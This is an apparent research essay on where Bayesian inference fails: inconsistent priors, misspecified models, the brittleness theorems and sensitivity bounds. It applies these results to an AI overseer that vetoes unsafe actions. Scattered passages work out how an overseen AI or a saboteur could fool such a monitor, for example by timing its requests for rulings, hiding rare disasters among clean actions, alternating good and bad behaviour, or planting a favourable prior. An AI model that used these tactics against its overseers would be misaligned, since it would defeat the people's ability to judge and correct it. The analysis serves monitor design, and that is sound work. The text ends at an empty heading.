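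Only the prior on $\alpha$ limits this. Let $t = \alpha/N$. For large $N$, the logarithm of $L_N$ is about $-N\,I(t)$, where $I(t) = (1+t)\ln(1+1/t) - 1$, a function that falls towards zero as $t$ grows. An exponential prior with rate $c$ has density $c\,e^{-c\alpha}$, which contributes $-cNt$. Both terms are proportional to $N$, so more data never let one overwhelm the other. The sum is largest where its derivative is zero, at the single solution of

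$$\frac{1}{t} - \ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{t}\right) = c$$

Linero proves that the posterior converges to a mixture with weight $t/(1+t)$ on $H$, the wrong guess, and the rest on $P_0$. For $c = 1$, the solution is $t = 0.466$, which puts 32% of the weight on $H$. For $c = 0.1$, it is $t = 1.94$, which puts 66% on $H$.

The weight on $H$ goes to zero under a half-normal prior on $\alpha$, whose tail falls faster than any exponential, but to 100% under a half-Cauchy prior, whose tail is much heavier. To see how this could affect a verdict, suppose the data are pressure readings from a tank, and 20% of them exceed a danger level, whereas only 1% would if $H$ were true.

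| Prior on $\alpha$ | Final weight on $H$ | Final estimate of dangerous readings |
|---|---|---|
| half-normal | 0% | 20% |
| exponential, $c$ = 10 | 7% | 18.6% |
| exponential, $c$ = 1 | 32% | 14.0% |
| exponential, $c$ = 0.1 | 66% | 7.5% |
| exponential, $c$ = 0.01 | 87% | 3.5% |
| half-Cauchy | 100% | 1% |

An overseer that vetoes anything above 5% would approve in the last two rows, even after a billion readings, although a simple count would show that one reading in five is dangerous. The result gets worse as the analyst tries to be vaguer about $\alpha$.

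Consistency isn't complete protection either. With a half-normal prior of scale 100, the same calculation gives $H$ a posterior probability of about 39% after 10,000 observations and 8% after a million.

One fix is to use a prior that satisfies Schwartz's condition. The Dirichlet process fails it because a discrete distribution is infinitely far in KL divergence from a continuous truth, so the process gives the truth's KL neighbourhoods no probability. A Dirichlet process mixture replaces each point with a smooth bump, such as a normal curve. Its distributions are therefore continuous, the model no longer predicts ties, and under known conditions the posterior is consistent even with a prior on $\alpha$. Linero also suggests keeping the original process and choosing $\alpha$ by how well it predicts held-out observations, instead of learning $\alpha$ by Bayes' rule.

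### Would anyone use such a prior?

Freedman built his 1963 priors to fail. Diaconis and Freedman admit to "malice aforethought", and report that Bayesians usually react by saying nobody would ever use a prior like that. Linero writes that inconsistency is not limited to contrived cases, though the better-known examples make it natural to assume so. He can imagine someone making the mistake in his own example, and he has seen it made. As a reviewer, he came across an analysis of many related groups in which the analyst wanted to "express ignorance" about the weight on a prior guess. Most people he mentioned the example to had not known that such a simple one existed.

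*On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) showed that adding a single point mass to a well-behaved stick-breaking prior can make it inconsistent. The resulting prior resembles those Harold Jeffreys, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, recommended for testing whether one special hypothesis is true. Ritov and colleagues describe a survey problem that also applies to audits. Each case has a known probability of being audited, and we want to estimate the overall rate of harm. Weighting each harmful case found by one over its audit probability gives the right answer. But if the prior on harm doesn't depend on the audit probabilities, they cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the Bayesian can't use them. When harm varies too irregularly from case to case, the posterior may never converge on the overall rate. In one of their constructions, five-eighths of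 the audited cases are harmful whether the true rate is five-eighths or one-half.

On the other side, Diaconis and Freedman, in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, found that conventional hierarchical priors are consistent for regression with normally distributed data. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, also make a strong case that failure is contrived once the prior meets Schwartz's condition. That condition guarantees convergence in the usual sense, but not the stronger convergence of the density itself. They know of only one counterexample to the stronger kind, which Andrew Barron published in 1988. The true density is uniform between 0 and 1, and half of the prior goes to comb-like densities that equal 2 on half of a set of tiny intervals and zero on the other half. However many observations arrive, some combs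 equal 2 at every one of them, so after $n$ observations the likelihood of such a comb is $2^n$ times that of the true density. Barron chose the prior weights so that the combs hold nearly all the posterior infinitely many times as data accumulate.

Bariletto and Walker show that this prior is consistent for every other true distribution in its class. They also prove that, in a broad class of models, any such failure requires a similar match between the prior and the true distribution. A statistician could arrange that match only by already knowing the truth. Even then, the damage may be small, because the average of all the combs under the prior is exactly uniform. An overseer that bases its rulings on the Bayes mixture should therefore lose much less than one that relies on the hypothesis it considers most probable.

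I find this convincing for priors that meet the KL condition, but the prior in Linero's example doesn't meet it, and the analyst would not have learned this from the output.

### Who could exploit an inconsistent prior?

Even without an attacker, the failure Linero describes occurs with probability one whenever the true distribution is continuous and differs from $H$. An AI under oversight benefits if $H$ understates the harm the AI does, but only by luck, because the designers chose $H$.

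Someone who helps to write the prior can do far more, and the theorems support this attack best. By Freedman's 1963 theorem, the saboteur can choose the exact falsehood that the overseer will end up believing. The standard objection, which Kleijn records, is that the construction requires knowledge of the truth. That is reassuring about honest statisticians, but less so about an AI whose own behaviour will generate the data, because it may know the distribution in advance. Linero's example doesn't require this knowledge, since a saboteur who supplies a favourable $H$ and a half-Cauchy prior on $\alpha$ brings the overseer to $H$ whatever continuous distribution the data come from. A half-Cauchy prior is also much less conspicuous than weights of $2^{-4^m}$, and a reviewer could easily mistake it for caution about $H$.

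In the remaining case, an adversary can't change the prior but can influence the process that generates the data, and looks for a truth for which the prior gives a bad posterior. Diaconis and Freedman recommend that designers run a "what if" test on a prior by simulating data from an imagined truth, computing the posterior, and revising the prior if the answer looks wrong. An adversary with a copy of the prior could run the same simulations to find the truths that fail this test.

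Whether an adversary can find a useful failure depends on the prior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* (Coram, 2002) describes a natural prior, due to Diaconis and Freedman, for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a number between 0 and 1. It cuts the interval into $2^k$ equal pieces, with $k$ random, and gives each piece its own probability of "yes". The posterior is consistent for every truth except possibly one, where the probability of "yes" is one-half everywhere. It can fail there if the prior gives too much weight to fine subdivisions. The outcomes are then pure noise, which an adversary can produce by tossing a coin, and the overseer may go on believing in a pattern that isn't there. In the location problem, by contrast, the adversary has to arrange errors with three peaks and can't choose which side of $\theta$ the estimate will fall on.

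Freedman's 1965 theorem implies that, for a topologically typical prior and a typical true distribution, the posterior wanders close to every distribution as data accumulate. An adversary who can choose when to ask for a ruling could therefore wait until the posterior is close to a distribution that suits them. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this would take, so it doesn't establish a practical attack. All these results also assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they don't cover an adversary who adapts to the overseer's verdicts.

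### Why a countable class escapes

None of this can happen if the truth is on the overseer's countable list of hypotheses with positive weight, as Doob's theorem implies. Schwartz's condition also holds in that case, because every KL neighbourhood of the truth contains the truth and so has positive prior weight. Countability alone isn't enough, since the prior in the severity example also covers a countable list, which includes hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth but not the truth itself.

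Adding the truth to that list repairs it, even if the truth's weight is tiny. Suppose the weight is $2^{-1000}$, as the universal prior would give to a program of 1,000 bits. Each incident multiplies the odds of the truth against the wrong hypothesis $Q$ by about 4/3, so the truth overtakes $Q$ after about 2,400 incidents. The universal prior includes every computable distribution, so Freedman's construction can't make it fail when the truth is computable. An adversary can still delay the overseer's correction by making the truth more complicated. In this example, each extra bit of program keeps the overseer believing $Q$ for about 2.4 more incidents.

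## What happens when none of the overseer's hypotheses is true?

Adding the true hypothesis to the overseer's list fixes the failures Freedman found, but designers can add it only if someone can write it down. If nobody can, Bayes' rule keeps shifting probability towards whichever false hypotheses have predicted best so far.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution $P^*$, and compare two hypotheses $h$ and $h'$. By the law of large numbers,

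$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{P(D \mid h)}{P(D \mid h')} \;\to\; \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, h') - \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, h)$$

so the odds shift exponentially fast towards the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence. If $h$ is closer to the truth by 0.01, every thousand observations multiply the odds in its favour by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

Berk proved in 1966 that when none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior concentrates on those closest to the truth in KL divergence. As Shalizi notes, Berk needed strong restrictions on the hypotheses. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to much larger classes and showed how fast the posterior concentrates. The prior must still put enough weight near the closest hypothesis, and the class can't be too complex, since in a very complex class some bad hypotheses will fit the data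 by luck.

The closest hypothesis is sometimes good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve to noisy data, and wrongly assumes the noise is normally distributed, can still learn the right curve. But the overseer can't tell from its own confidence whether the closest hypothesis is good enough, because the posterior narrows around it much as it would around the truth. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that collecting more data reduces the influence of the prior but generally not the effect of a wrong model.

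The designers also can't tell in advance from the prior alone whether the overseer's posterior will converge. Shalizi extended the convergence result to dependent data, but his conditions involve both the prior and the process that generates the data. He doubts that conditions on the prior alone can guarantee convergence when every hypothesis is false, at least with his techniques.

### Right about everything common

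The hypothesis that is closest to the truth overall can still be badly wrong about the one event the overseer has to judge. Suppose each of an AI's actions ends in one of three ways (cleanly, with a warning, or in disaster) and the overseer has two hypotheses.

| | Truth | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79% | 79.99% | 59% |
| Warning | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Disaster | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
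| KL divergence of the truth from the hypothesis | – | 0.036 | 0.092 |

B has the disaster rate exactly right, while A understates it a hundredfold. A is still closer to the truth overall because B is wrong about warnings, which are far more common than disasters. After 1,000 actions and about ten disasters, the odds typically favour A by about $10^{24}$ to one, so the overseer puts the chance that the next action causes a disaster at one in 10,000.

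An AI that chooses its own actions could exploit this. Each disaster multiplies the odds in favour of B by 100, while each clean action multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.36, so about fifteen clean actions offset one disaster. If the AI avoids warnings, it can cause a disaster in one action out of twenty and the overseer will still become increasingly certain of A.

In this example, the designers could add a hypothesis that gets both rates right. The problem is harder to spot when a model ties rare events to common ones. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, a 2013 paper, considers a Bayesian who uses a parametric family to estimate the chance that some quantity exceeds a threshold. Suppose the family contains every normal curve, but the quantity really follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, also bell-shaped but with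 much heavier tails. The closest normal curve has the correct mean and standard deviation, but under it the chance of a reading more than five standard deviations above the mean is one in 3.5 million. The true chance is about one in 620.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle on either. Suppose someone keeps flipping a fair coin, and the overseer's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. It starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds are always

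$$1.5^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

A lead of 12 heads gives odds of 130 to one. After 10,000 flips, the lead has a standard deviation of 100, so the natural logarithm of the odds has a standard deviation of about 40. Half the time, the overseer will favour one hypothesis over the other by more than 500 billion to one, although the two are equally wrong.

The lead is a symmetric random walk, which eventually reaches every whole number. Someone who can choose when to stop is therefore certain to get odds of 130 to one for whichever hypothesis they choose. The average wait is infinite, but the chance of reaching those odds is about 50% within 320 flips and 90% within 10,000. If one of the hypotheses were true, the probability that the odds against it ever reached 130 to one would be at most 1/130, by Ville's inequality.

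Suppose the overseer expects warnings in 40% of test runs if a script is sound and 60% if it is faulty, but the script actually produces them in 50%. An AI that reports every run honestly but chooses when to ask for a ruling is certain to get approval. In the earlier script example, where the "faulty" hypothesis was true, an AI with the same freedom got the script approved only 31% of the time.

A near tie can also mislead the overseer. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the 60% hypothesis is closer to the truth and the overseer eventually settles on it, but there is a 62% chance that the odds at some point reach 130 to one in favour of the 40% hypothesis. At 55% heads, the chance is 9%. An adversary who controls the data source can try to keep it near the midpoint between the two hypotheses.

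Such overconfidence also occurs in practice. *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a 2018 paper about inferring evolutionary trees, finds that the more wrong of two models can often receive strong support in large but finite datasets. This happens when the models err in opposite directions. If the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 40% and 42%, both err in the same direction, and the better one easily receives more support. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents prominent cases in macroeconomics and neuroscience where nearly all the probability went to a single model, although other measures showed little difference in fit.

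The overseer can detect the problem from the history of its posterior, even when the current value doesn't show it. If one of the two coin hypotheses were true, the odds would return to even only four times on average, no matter how long the flipping went on. With a fair coin, they return about 80 times in the first 10,000 flips. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) discuss a similar coin example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* and suggest a check of this kind. They prove that, under some conditions, a Bayesian expects its own posterior to concentrate quickly, so repeated failure to concentrate is evidence that the model is wrong.

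### When the closest hypothesis loses

In large hypothesis classes, the posterior may never concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the truth, even when that hypothesis is unique and starts with most of the prior weight. Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004, longer version 2007) for a problem in which the Bayesian predicts a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method of choosing hypotheses.

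The Bayesian has an infinite list of classifiers, which are rules for guessing an example's label. One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. Each of the others is wrong, say, 35% of the time, because they all give the right answer on the 30% of examples that are easy, and on the other 70% each in effect guesses by tossing its own coin. To apply Bayes' rule, the Bayesian turns each classifier into a probabilistic hypothesis by assuming that its errors are random noise, unrelated to the input. That assumption is false here, so none of the hypotheses is true.

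After $m$ examples, about $0.7m$ of them are hard. A bad classifier has a chance of about $2^{-0.7m}$ of guessing them all correctly, so one of the first $2^{0.7m}$ or so probably has a perfect record. If prior weights fall roughly in proportion to $1/k$ down the list, this lucky classifier has a prior weight of about $2^{-0.7m}$, and it fits the data perfectly. The good classifier has a large prior weight, but because it is wrong on a fifth of the examples, its likelihood is about $0.2^{0.2m} \times 0.8^{0.8m}$, or $2^{-0.72m}$. For large $m$, the lucky classifier therefore has more posterior weight. It makes mistakes as more examples arrive, but by then another bad classifier further down the list has a perfect record.

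The Bayesian therefore keeps making errors about 35% of the time, however much data it sees. When the best possible error rate is 20%, Grünwald and Langford's construction works for any bad error rate up to 36%. It works even if the good classifier starts with 99% of the prior, which would guarantee success if the corresponding hypothesis were true.

The data contain enough information to find the good classifier. A simple method finds it by adding a penalty for low prior weight to each classifier's observed error rate and selecting the lowest total. In this example, the lucky classifier's penalty alone is about 0.49, while the good classifier has an observed error rate of 0.20 and a penalty that shrinks towards zero, so the good classifier has the lower total.

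The log-loss bound also limits the Bayesian's error rate, since each wrong guess adds at least one bit of loss. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the construction can make the Bayesian wrong 4% of the time, and no construction can raise its long-run average error rate above about 8%. Grünwald and Langford also concede that statisticians have mostly applied this way of turning classifiers into hypotheses to classifiers with continuous outputs, whereas theirs output only 0 or 1.

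### A good mixture of bad hypotheses

Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in a more ordinary problem, linear regression. In their main experiment, the Bayesian predicts a number from up to 50 inputs, of which only four matter. It averages over models that use different numbers of inputs, and every model assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere. In reality, half the data points are "easy", with every input and the outcome exactly zero. The other half have twice the average noise variance. The models include the true regression function, and the hypothesis closest to the truth uses it, so only the noise assumption is wrong.

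The posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, even though the easy points lie exactly on the line the Bayesian should learn. Up to about 100 observations, the Bayesian's average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis, and it underestimated its own error. It then recovered slowly. Recovery took much longer with 100 candidate inputs than with 50, which suggests that it might never happen with infinitely many, though Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this. The Bayesian performed very well when they made the noise the same everywhere, and most of the problem went away when they kept the easy points but gave the data less weight in Bayes' rule.

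The log-loss bound still held throughout. For the first hundred or so observations, the Bayes mixture also had a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis. Similarly, in the coin example, a mixture with equal weights on the 40% and 60% hypotheses gives heads a probability of 50%, which is correct even though both hypotheses are wrong.

In the regression problem, the mixture's predictions had a very narrow spread at the easy points, where the outcome never varied, and a wider spread elsewhere. No single hypothesis can do this, because each has the same noise variance everywhere. The narrow spread reduced the mixture's log loss at the easy points by more than its wrong predicted averages increased it at the others. Squared error depends only on the predicted averages, so the mixture did well on log loss, the measure used in Bayesian updating, and badly on squared error, which the experimenters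 cared about. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression". About 90 observations into one run, the mixture was ahead of the best hypothesis by a margin that had a probability below $e^{-30}$ under the Bayesian's own model.

An overseer has the same problem if its verdict depends on something other than log loss. It may have forecast its sensor readings well and still misjudge the average damage from an unfamiliar action.

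This gap between the mixture and the best hypothesis could not arise if the class contained every mixture of its members. For linear regression, however, the class would then have to include noise distributions of almost any shape. Adding the mixtures would also create a difficulty in the classification problem, because the mixture closest to the truth can be a worse classifier than the best one on the original list.

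Grünwald and van Ommen call their experiment "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same failure. They also found that several standard alternatives to Bayesian model averaging, including some forms of cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data. An AI under oversight could create easy points by filling half its log with trivial tasks. That might make the overseer less accurate and more confident, but the AI would not control the direction of the errors, so it could not count on a particular harmful action looking safe.

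### An overseer smaller than its world

For an overseer of capable AI systems, misspecification is the normal case, even when the modelling is careful. *Embedded Agency* explains that an agent that is part of the world would need a complete model of itself to model the world completely, and that model would be as large as the agent. The world may also react to the agent's beliefs. In the essay's example, someone maps the future route of a road, but the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so no map can be accurate. An AI that reads the overseer's verdicts before it acts can likewise make them wrong.

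*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* makes a related argument from computational complexity. A Bayesian that has to evaluate its hypotheses can hold only hypotheses that are simpler to compute than it is. It therefore assigns probability one to the world being simpler to compute than it is. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief".

The essay also gives an example in which a Bayesian never finds even a good approximation. The Bayesian assumes it is watching a coin with a fixed bias and initially considers all biases equally likely. The sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. At the end of every block, the Bayesian gives a probability of about two-thirds to the outcome that filled that block, but the next block contains only the other outcome. Shalizi's convergence theorem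 does not apply, because it requires each hypothesis's average log-likelihood to converge, and here the averages keep oscillating. An AI could produce a sequence like this by alternating between ever longer periods of good and bad behaviour.

One commenter on the essay objects that a learner may not need to compute a hypothesis to identify it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute in general. But if the learner can choose the network, it can submit $n$ points that are all connected to each other, and the answer will be $n$ for the first function and 1 for the second. Someone replied that the example works but such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses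 that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

### Would a universal class avoid the problem?

One response is to make the overseer larger than any world it might face by giving it the universal prior. It would then soon recognize the doubling blocks, because a short program can generate them. *Embedded Agency* adds that such a reasoner need not assume that the world is computable, since by the log-loss bound it will predict nearly as well as any computable predictor. But the bound covers only predictive accuracy, so if the truth is outside the overseer's hypothesis class, its posterior can still oscillate forever, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities or causes can still be wrong.

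The class should also contain worlds that respond to the overseer, which is a harder problem. Game theorists call it the grain of truth problem. Each player must give positive probability to the other's real strategy, which depends on what the other believes about the first player. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers agents that predict a whole universe, including themselves. The true universe then depends on the agents' own priors and planning methods, so their designers cannot treat it as fixed in advance. The paper calls the assumption that such an agent's prior contains the truth "a very powerful one".

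*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a suitable class exists, containing every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesians whose priors cover the class. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Where any definite answer would create a paradox, the oracle answers at random. If the contrary weather in Belot's snow example depended on the oracle's answer about the forecast, the forecaster could say 50%, the oracle could answer at random, and it would snow half the time.

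So realizability is possible in principle even for an overseer whose subjects respond to it. But the strategies in this class are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them better and better, but there is no way to tell how close it has come. A real overseer would have to act on one of those approximations. An AI able to run the same program could compute the forecast and do the opposite, with no random oracle to prevent it. This works against any forecasting program that always gives an answer, whatever its hypotheses.

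## How far can a small change in the prior or the model move the verdict?

An overseer's hypotheses will nearly always be at least slightly wrong, so its designers need to know how much harm a slight error can do. Often it does very little. If the prior probability that a script is faulty is 21% instead of 20%, the posterior after three clean runs is 4.4% instead of 4.1%, and the overseer approves the script either way. But some changes of the same size reverse a verdict, and if the overseer's sensors are precise, much smaller changes can too.

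### When part of the prior is open to dispute

Sensitivity analysis replaces a single prior with a class of priors and computes the range of posteriors they produce. In the simplest class, the designers trust most of their prior but allow a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, called the contamination, to be any distribution.

The probability of "unsafe" is highest when all the contamination goes to whichever unsafe hypothesis gave the recorded data the highest probability, $L$. Let $p$ be the original posterior probability of "unsafe", and let $m$ be the marginal likelihood, the probability that the original Bayes mixture gave to the data. Then the upper bound is

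$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m\,p + \varepsilon L}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon L}$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%, $m$ is 0.01, $L$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The numerator is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0051. The denominator is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149, so the upper bound is about 34%.

| Contamination | Highest probability of "unsafe" if $m$ = 0.01 | Highest probability of "unsafe" if $m$ = 0.25 |
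|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 34% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 73% | 10% |
| 10% | 85% | 19% |

When $m$ is 0.01, contamination of 0.1% is enough to change the verdict of an overseer that vetoes anything with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe. The best unsafe hypothesis must have had at most 0.02% of the prior, or its good predictions would have raised it above 1% of the posterior. Moving one percentage point of the prior onto it therefore makes it at least fifty times as likely as before. The same contamination matters much less when the original mixture predicted the data fairly well, as in the right-hand column.

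Someone who wants a dangerous action approved would put the contamination on a hypothesis under which the action is safe. Suppose that after twenty pass-or-fail tests the overseer is 90% sure the action is unsafe, and its mixture gave the exact sequence of results a probability of one in a million. If a safe hypothesis given 1% of the prior had predicted all twenty results with certainty, the probability that the action is unsafe would fall from 90% to less than 0.01%. An AI that controls the results might be able to write down such a hypothesis before the tests, though hardly anyone else could.

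Wang and Gorodetsky (2025) proved a general limit on such effects in *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches in Bayesian Sequential Learning*. They measure the change in the prior by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The distance between the posteriors is at most the distance between the priors, multiplied by the highest likelihood of any hypothesis and divided by the marginal likelihood. If no hypothesis has a likelihood above 0.5, the multiplier in the worked example is 0.5/0.01 = 50. A 1% change in the prior can then move any posterior probability by at most 50 percentage points, and the worst contamination moves it by 33 points. An earlier bound in Sprungk's (2019) *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* is twice as large, so it would rule nothing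 out in this case.

The multiplier tends to grow as data accumulate, because the best hypothesis predicts a long record much better than the average one does. So the posterior becomes more sensitive to the prior. Sprungk explains why this is consistent with the theorems on convergence to the truth, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose an overseer has an even prior over warning rates. Deleting every rate between 29.5% and 30.5% moves only 1% of that prior. But if the true rate is 30%, then after 100,000 test runs the original posterior has nearly all its weight in that range, while the altered posterior has none there.

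The damage in this example is slight, since the altered overseer still forecasts warnings to within half a percentage point. It would be serious if the deleted hypotheses made different predictions about harm from the others. If the only theory that describes a certain danger starts with 1% of the prior, a saboteur who deletes it changes the prior by 0.01, and no amount of data will then raise the theory's probability above zero.

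### The brittleness theorems

These limits apply when someone moves weight between hypotheses. The mathematicians Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan studied small changes to the hypotheses themselves and found no comparable limit.

Suppose a pressure sensor records one of 1,000 values, and the overseer's "safe" and "unsafe" hypotheses both give the value 417 a probability of 0.001. Someone then alters the unsafe hypothesis so that it gives 417 a probability of zero and spreads the missing 0.001 over the other values. This moves its distribution by a total variation distance of only 0.001. But if the sensor records 417, the altered hypothesis has a posterior probability of zero, even if thousands of other readings favour "unsafe" by a million to one. With a sensor that records one of a million values, a change of one in a million has the same effect.

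*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* proves two general results. In one, someone may replace each hypothesis in an ordinary Bayesian model with any distribution within a distance $\alpha$ of it. Suppose $\alpha$ is larger than the probability that any hypothesis gives to any single reading, at the sensor's precision. Then, for any set of readings, however large, some choice of replacements moves the posterior estimate arbitrarily close to, or beyond, the most extreme value that the original prior allows. This holds for the Prokhorov distance, which treats two distributions as close if a small shift in the outcomes and a small change in their probabilities would turn one into the other. Under somewhat stronger conditions, it also holds for total variation, for instance when the overseer wants to know the probability that a reading exceeds a danger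 level.

The other result concerns an analyst who has only finitely many facts to put into a prior. The unknown distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, and the analyst assigns probabilities to the possible values of its first $k$ moments (the mean, the mean of the squares, the mean of the cubes and so on). Many priors fit these probabilities. As the data become more precise, the posterior estimates of the mean under these priors come to span the entire range from 0 to 1, for any $k$ and any number of observations.

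This can happen even when the analyst has specified how probable each mean is. Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, give a simple example with one hypothesis for each possible mean, all equally likely in advance. The data are a million different readings, all below 0.1, yet the posterior estimate of the mean is above 0.99. Under each hypothesis with a mean up to 0.99, all readings equal the mean exactly, so the first two readings refute it. The hypotheses with higher means survive because, although nearly all readings under them would equal some number close to the mean, they leave a tiny chance of getting one of the million values that the sensor in fact recorded.

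The stability theorems still hold in these examples. As Sprungk notes, the choice of distance is crucial. Suppose the unsafe hypothesis has half the prior and someone removes 417 from that hypothesis. Half of the prior now belongs to a different hypothesis, so the total variation distance between the two priors is 0.5, and a stability theorem allows a change of that size to have a large effect. The change looks tiny only when one compares the hypotheses' predictions, as an engineer checking a sensor model would probably do.

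### Learning against robustness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan also claim that learning and robustness conflict. In their example, the readings lie between 0 and 1. The analyst specifies only that their expected average is 3/8 and wants to know how often they reach 3/4. Before any data arrive, the answer is at most one-half, because a higher frequency would push the average above 3/8.

They then require every hypothesis to give the recorded data a probability within a factor $\alpha$ of some reference value. If $\alpha$ is 1, all hypotheses predict the data equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. The method is then perfectly robust but learns nothing. If $\alpha$ is 2, one hypothesis can give the data four times the probability that another does, which can turn even odds into four to one and raise the upper bound to 80%. If $\alpha$ is 10, the odds can reach 100 to one, and the bound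 is 99%.

The bound is looser if the tolerance applies to each reading separately, because the factors multiply. With a 1% tolerance per reading, the bound is 88% after 100 readings and over 99.99% after 500.

This claim is partly true. An overseer learns because its hypotheses give the data different probabilities, so an error in those probabilities must affect what it learns. But the effect can be small. The same paper describes a bag of 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in ten flips, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads rises from 1% to 91%. If the "fair" coins really land heads 49% of the time, the correct answer is 92.5%. An analyst who believes that they are fair and that the bag holds 100 coins gets 91.2%. The analyst still learns a great deal from the ten flips, and the two wrong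 assumptions shift the answer by only 1.3 percentage points.

Here the analyst's errors concern only two numbers. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan agree that Bayesian methods are robust when a finite list of numbers can describe everything the analyst doesn't know. But their theorems concern an analyst who fixes finitely many features of a distribution and leaves infinitely many open, including the exact probability of each reading.

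### Are the worst cases realistic?

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the proofs but deny that they reveal a breakdown of Bayesian inference. Their main objection is that the harmful models depend on the observed data. One of their examples uses a family of smooth curves, one for each possible mean, and four readings drawn from the curve with mean 0.30. The posterior estimate is a sensible 0.26. Cutting a narrow notch at each of the four readings in every curve with a mean below 0.99 pushes the estimate above 0.99. But the curves without notches make the data extremely improbable. With a mean of 0.99, the chance of four readings at or below 0.40 is about $10^{-38}$. Nobody would know where to put the notches before seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards.

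*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* responds that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data. This is also true of contamination, since the worst case puts all of $\varepsilon$ on the hypothesis that best fitted the data. But if contamination is limited to hypotheses the designers wrote down in advance, the data determine only which of them is worst, whereas the brittleness theorems also allow new hypotheses tailored to the readings.

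*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a blog post by Owhadi and Scovel, reports that the problem persists in another form when the perturbation can't depend on the data. The perturbation then removes the small amount of prior weight near the true distribution, much as in the example of the deleted warning rates. In the comments, the statistician Christian Hennig objected that a Bayesian can refuse to use a prior that rules out a serious contender for the truth. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this works if the truth is in the class and the parameters have a bounded range. If the range is unbounded, some neighbourhoods must have almost no prior weight, so a tiny change can empty them. If the truth is outside the class, their results suggest that even a smooth, sensible-looking prior is not robust.

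*Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), by Owhadi and Scovel, considers all priors that agree on finitely many moments. In his review for *Mathematical Reviews* (MR3407720), the statistician Michael Evans criticises the size of this class and sees no clear reason to judge robustness by it. If a class contains one prior that is certain of the lowest possible answer and another that is certain of the highest, the posteriors will trivially cover the whole range. Evans adds that other methods, such as maximum likelihood, also misbehave when the model is too general. Owhadi and Scovel grant in the paper that brittleness doesn't seem to be mainly a fault of Bayesian methods.

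Evans also argues that real statistical problems are always finite, because every instrument has limited range and precision. A continuous distribution is a convenient approximation to a finite one, so a paradox that disappears in the finite case is caused by the approximation.

This defence is weaker than it appears, because the pressure sensor with 1,000 values is already finite. The effect depends on how large the model's error is compared with the probability of a single reading. If the sensor recorded only ten equally likely values, a change of 0.001 could alter the probability of any reading by at most 1%, and no single reading could eliminate a hypothesis. An overseer that reads whole log files is at the other extreme, because almost any particular file has a minuscule probability. Owhadi and Scovel say that rounding the data coarsely enough restores robustness but somewhat weakens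 convergence. Coarsened posteriors, a later method, also discard some of the detail in the data.

Evans advises checking whether the data are surprising under every hypothesis, and then whether the truth appears to lie where the prior put little weight. This would catch the notched curves, since the surviving hypotheses gave the data a probability of around $10^{-38}$. It would not catch the removal of 417 if both pressure hypotheses had predicted the other readings equally well, because the surviving hypothesis would then fit the whole record. So checking protects an overseer well against a change that overturns strong evidence, but poorly against one that decides between hypotheses the other evidence supports equally.

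### Who moves last?

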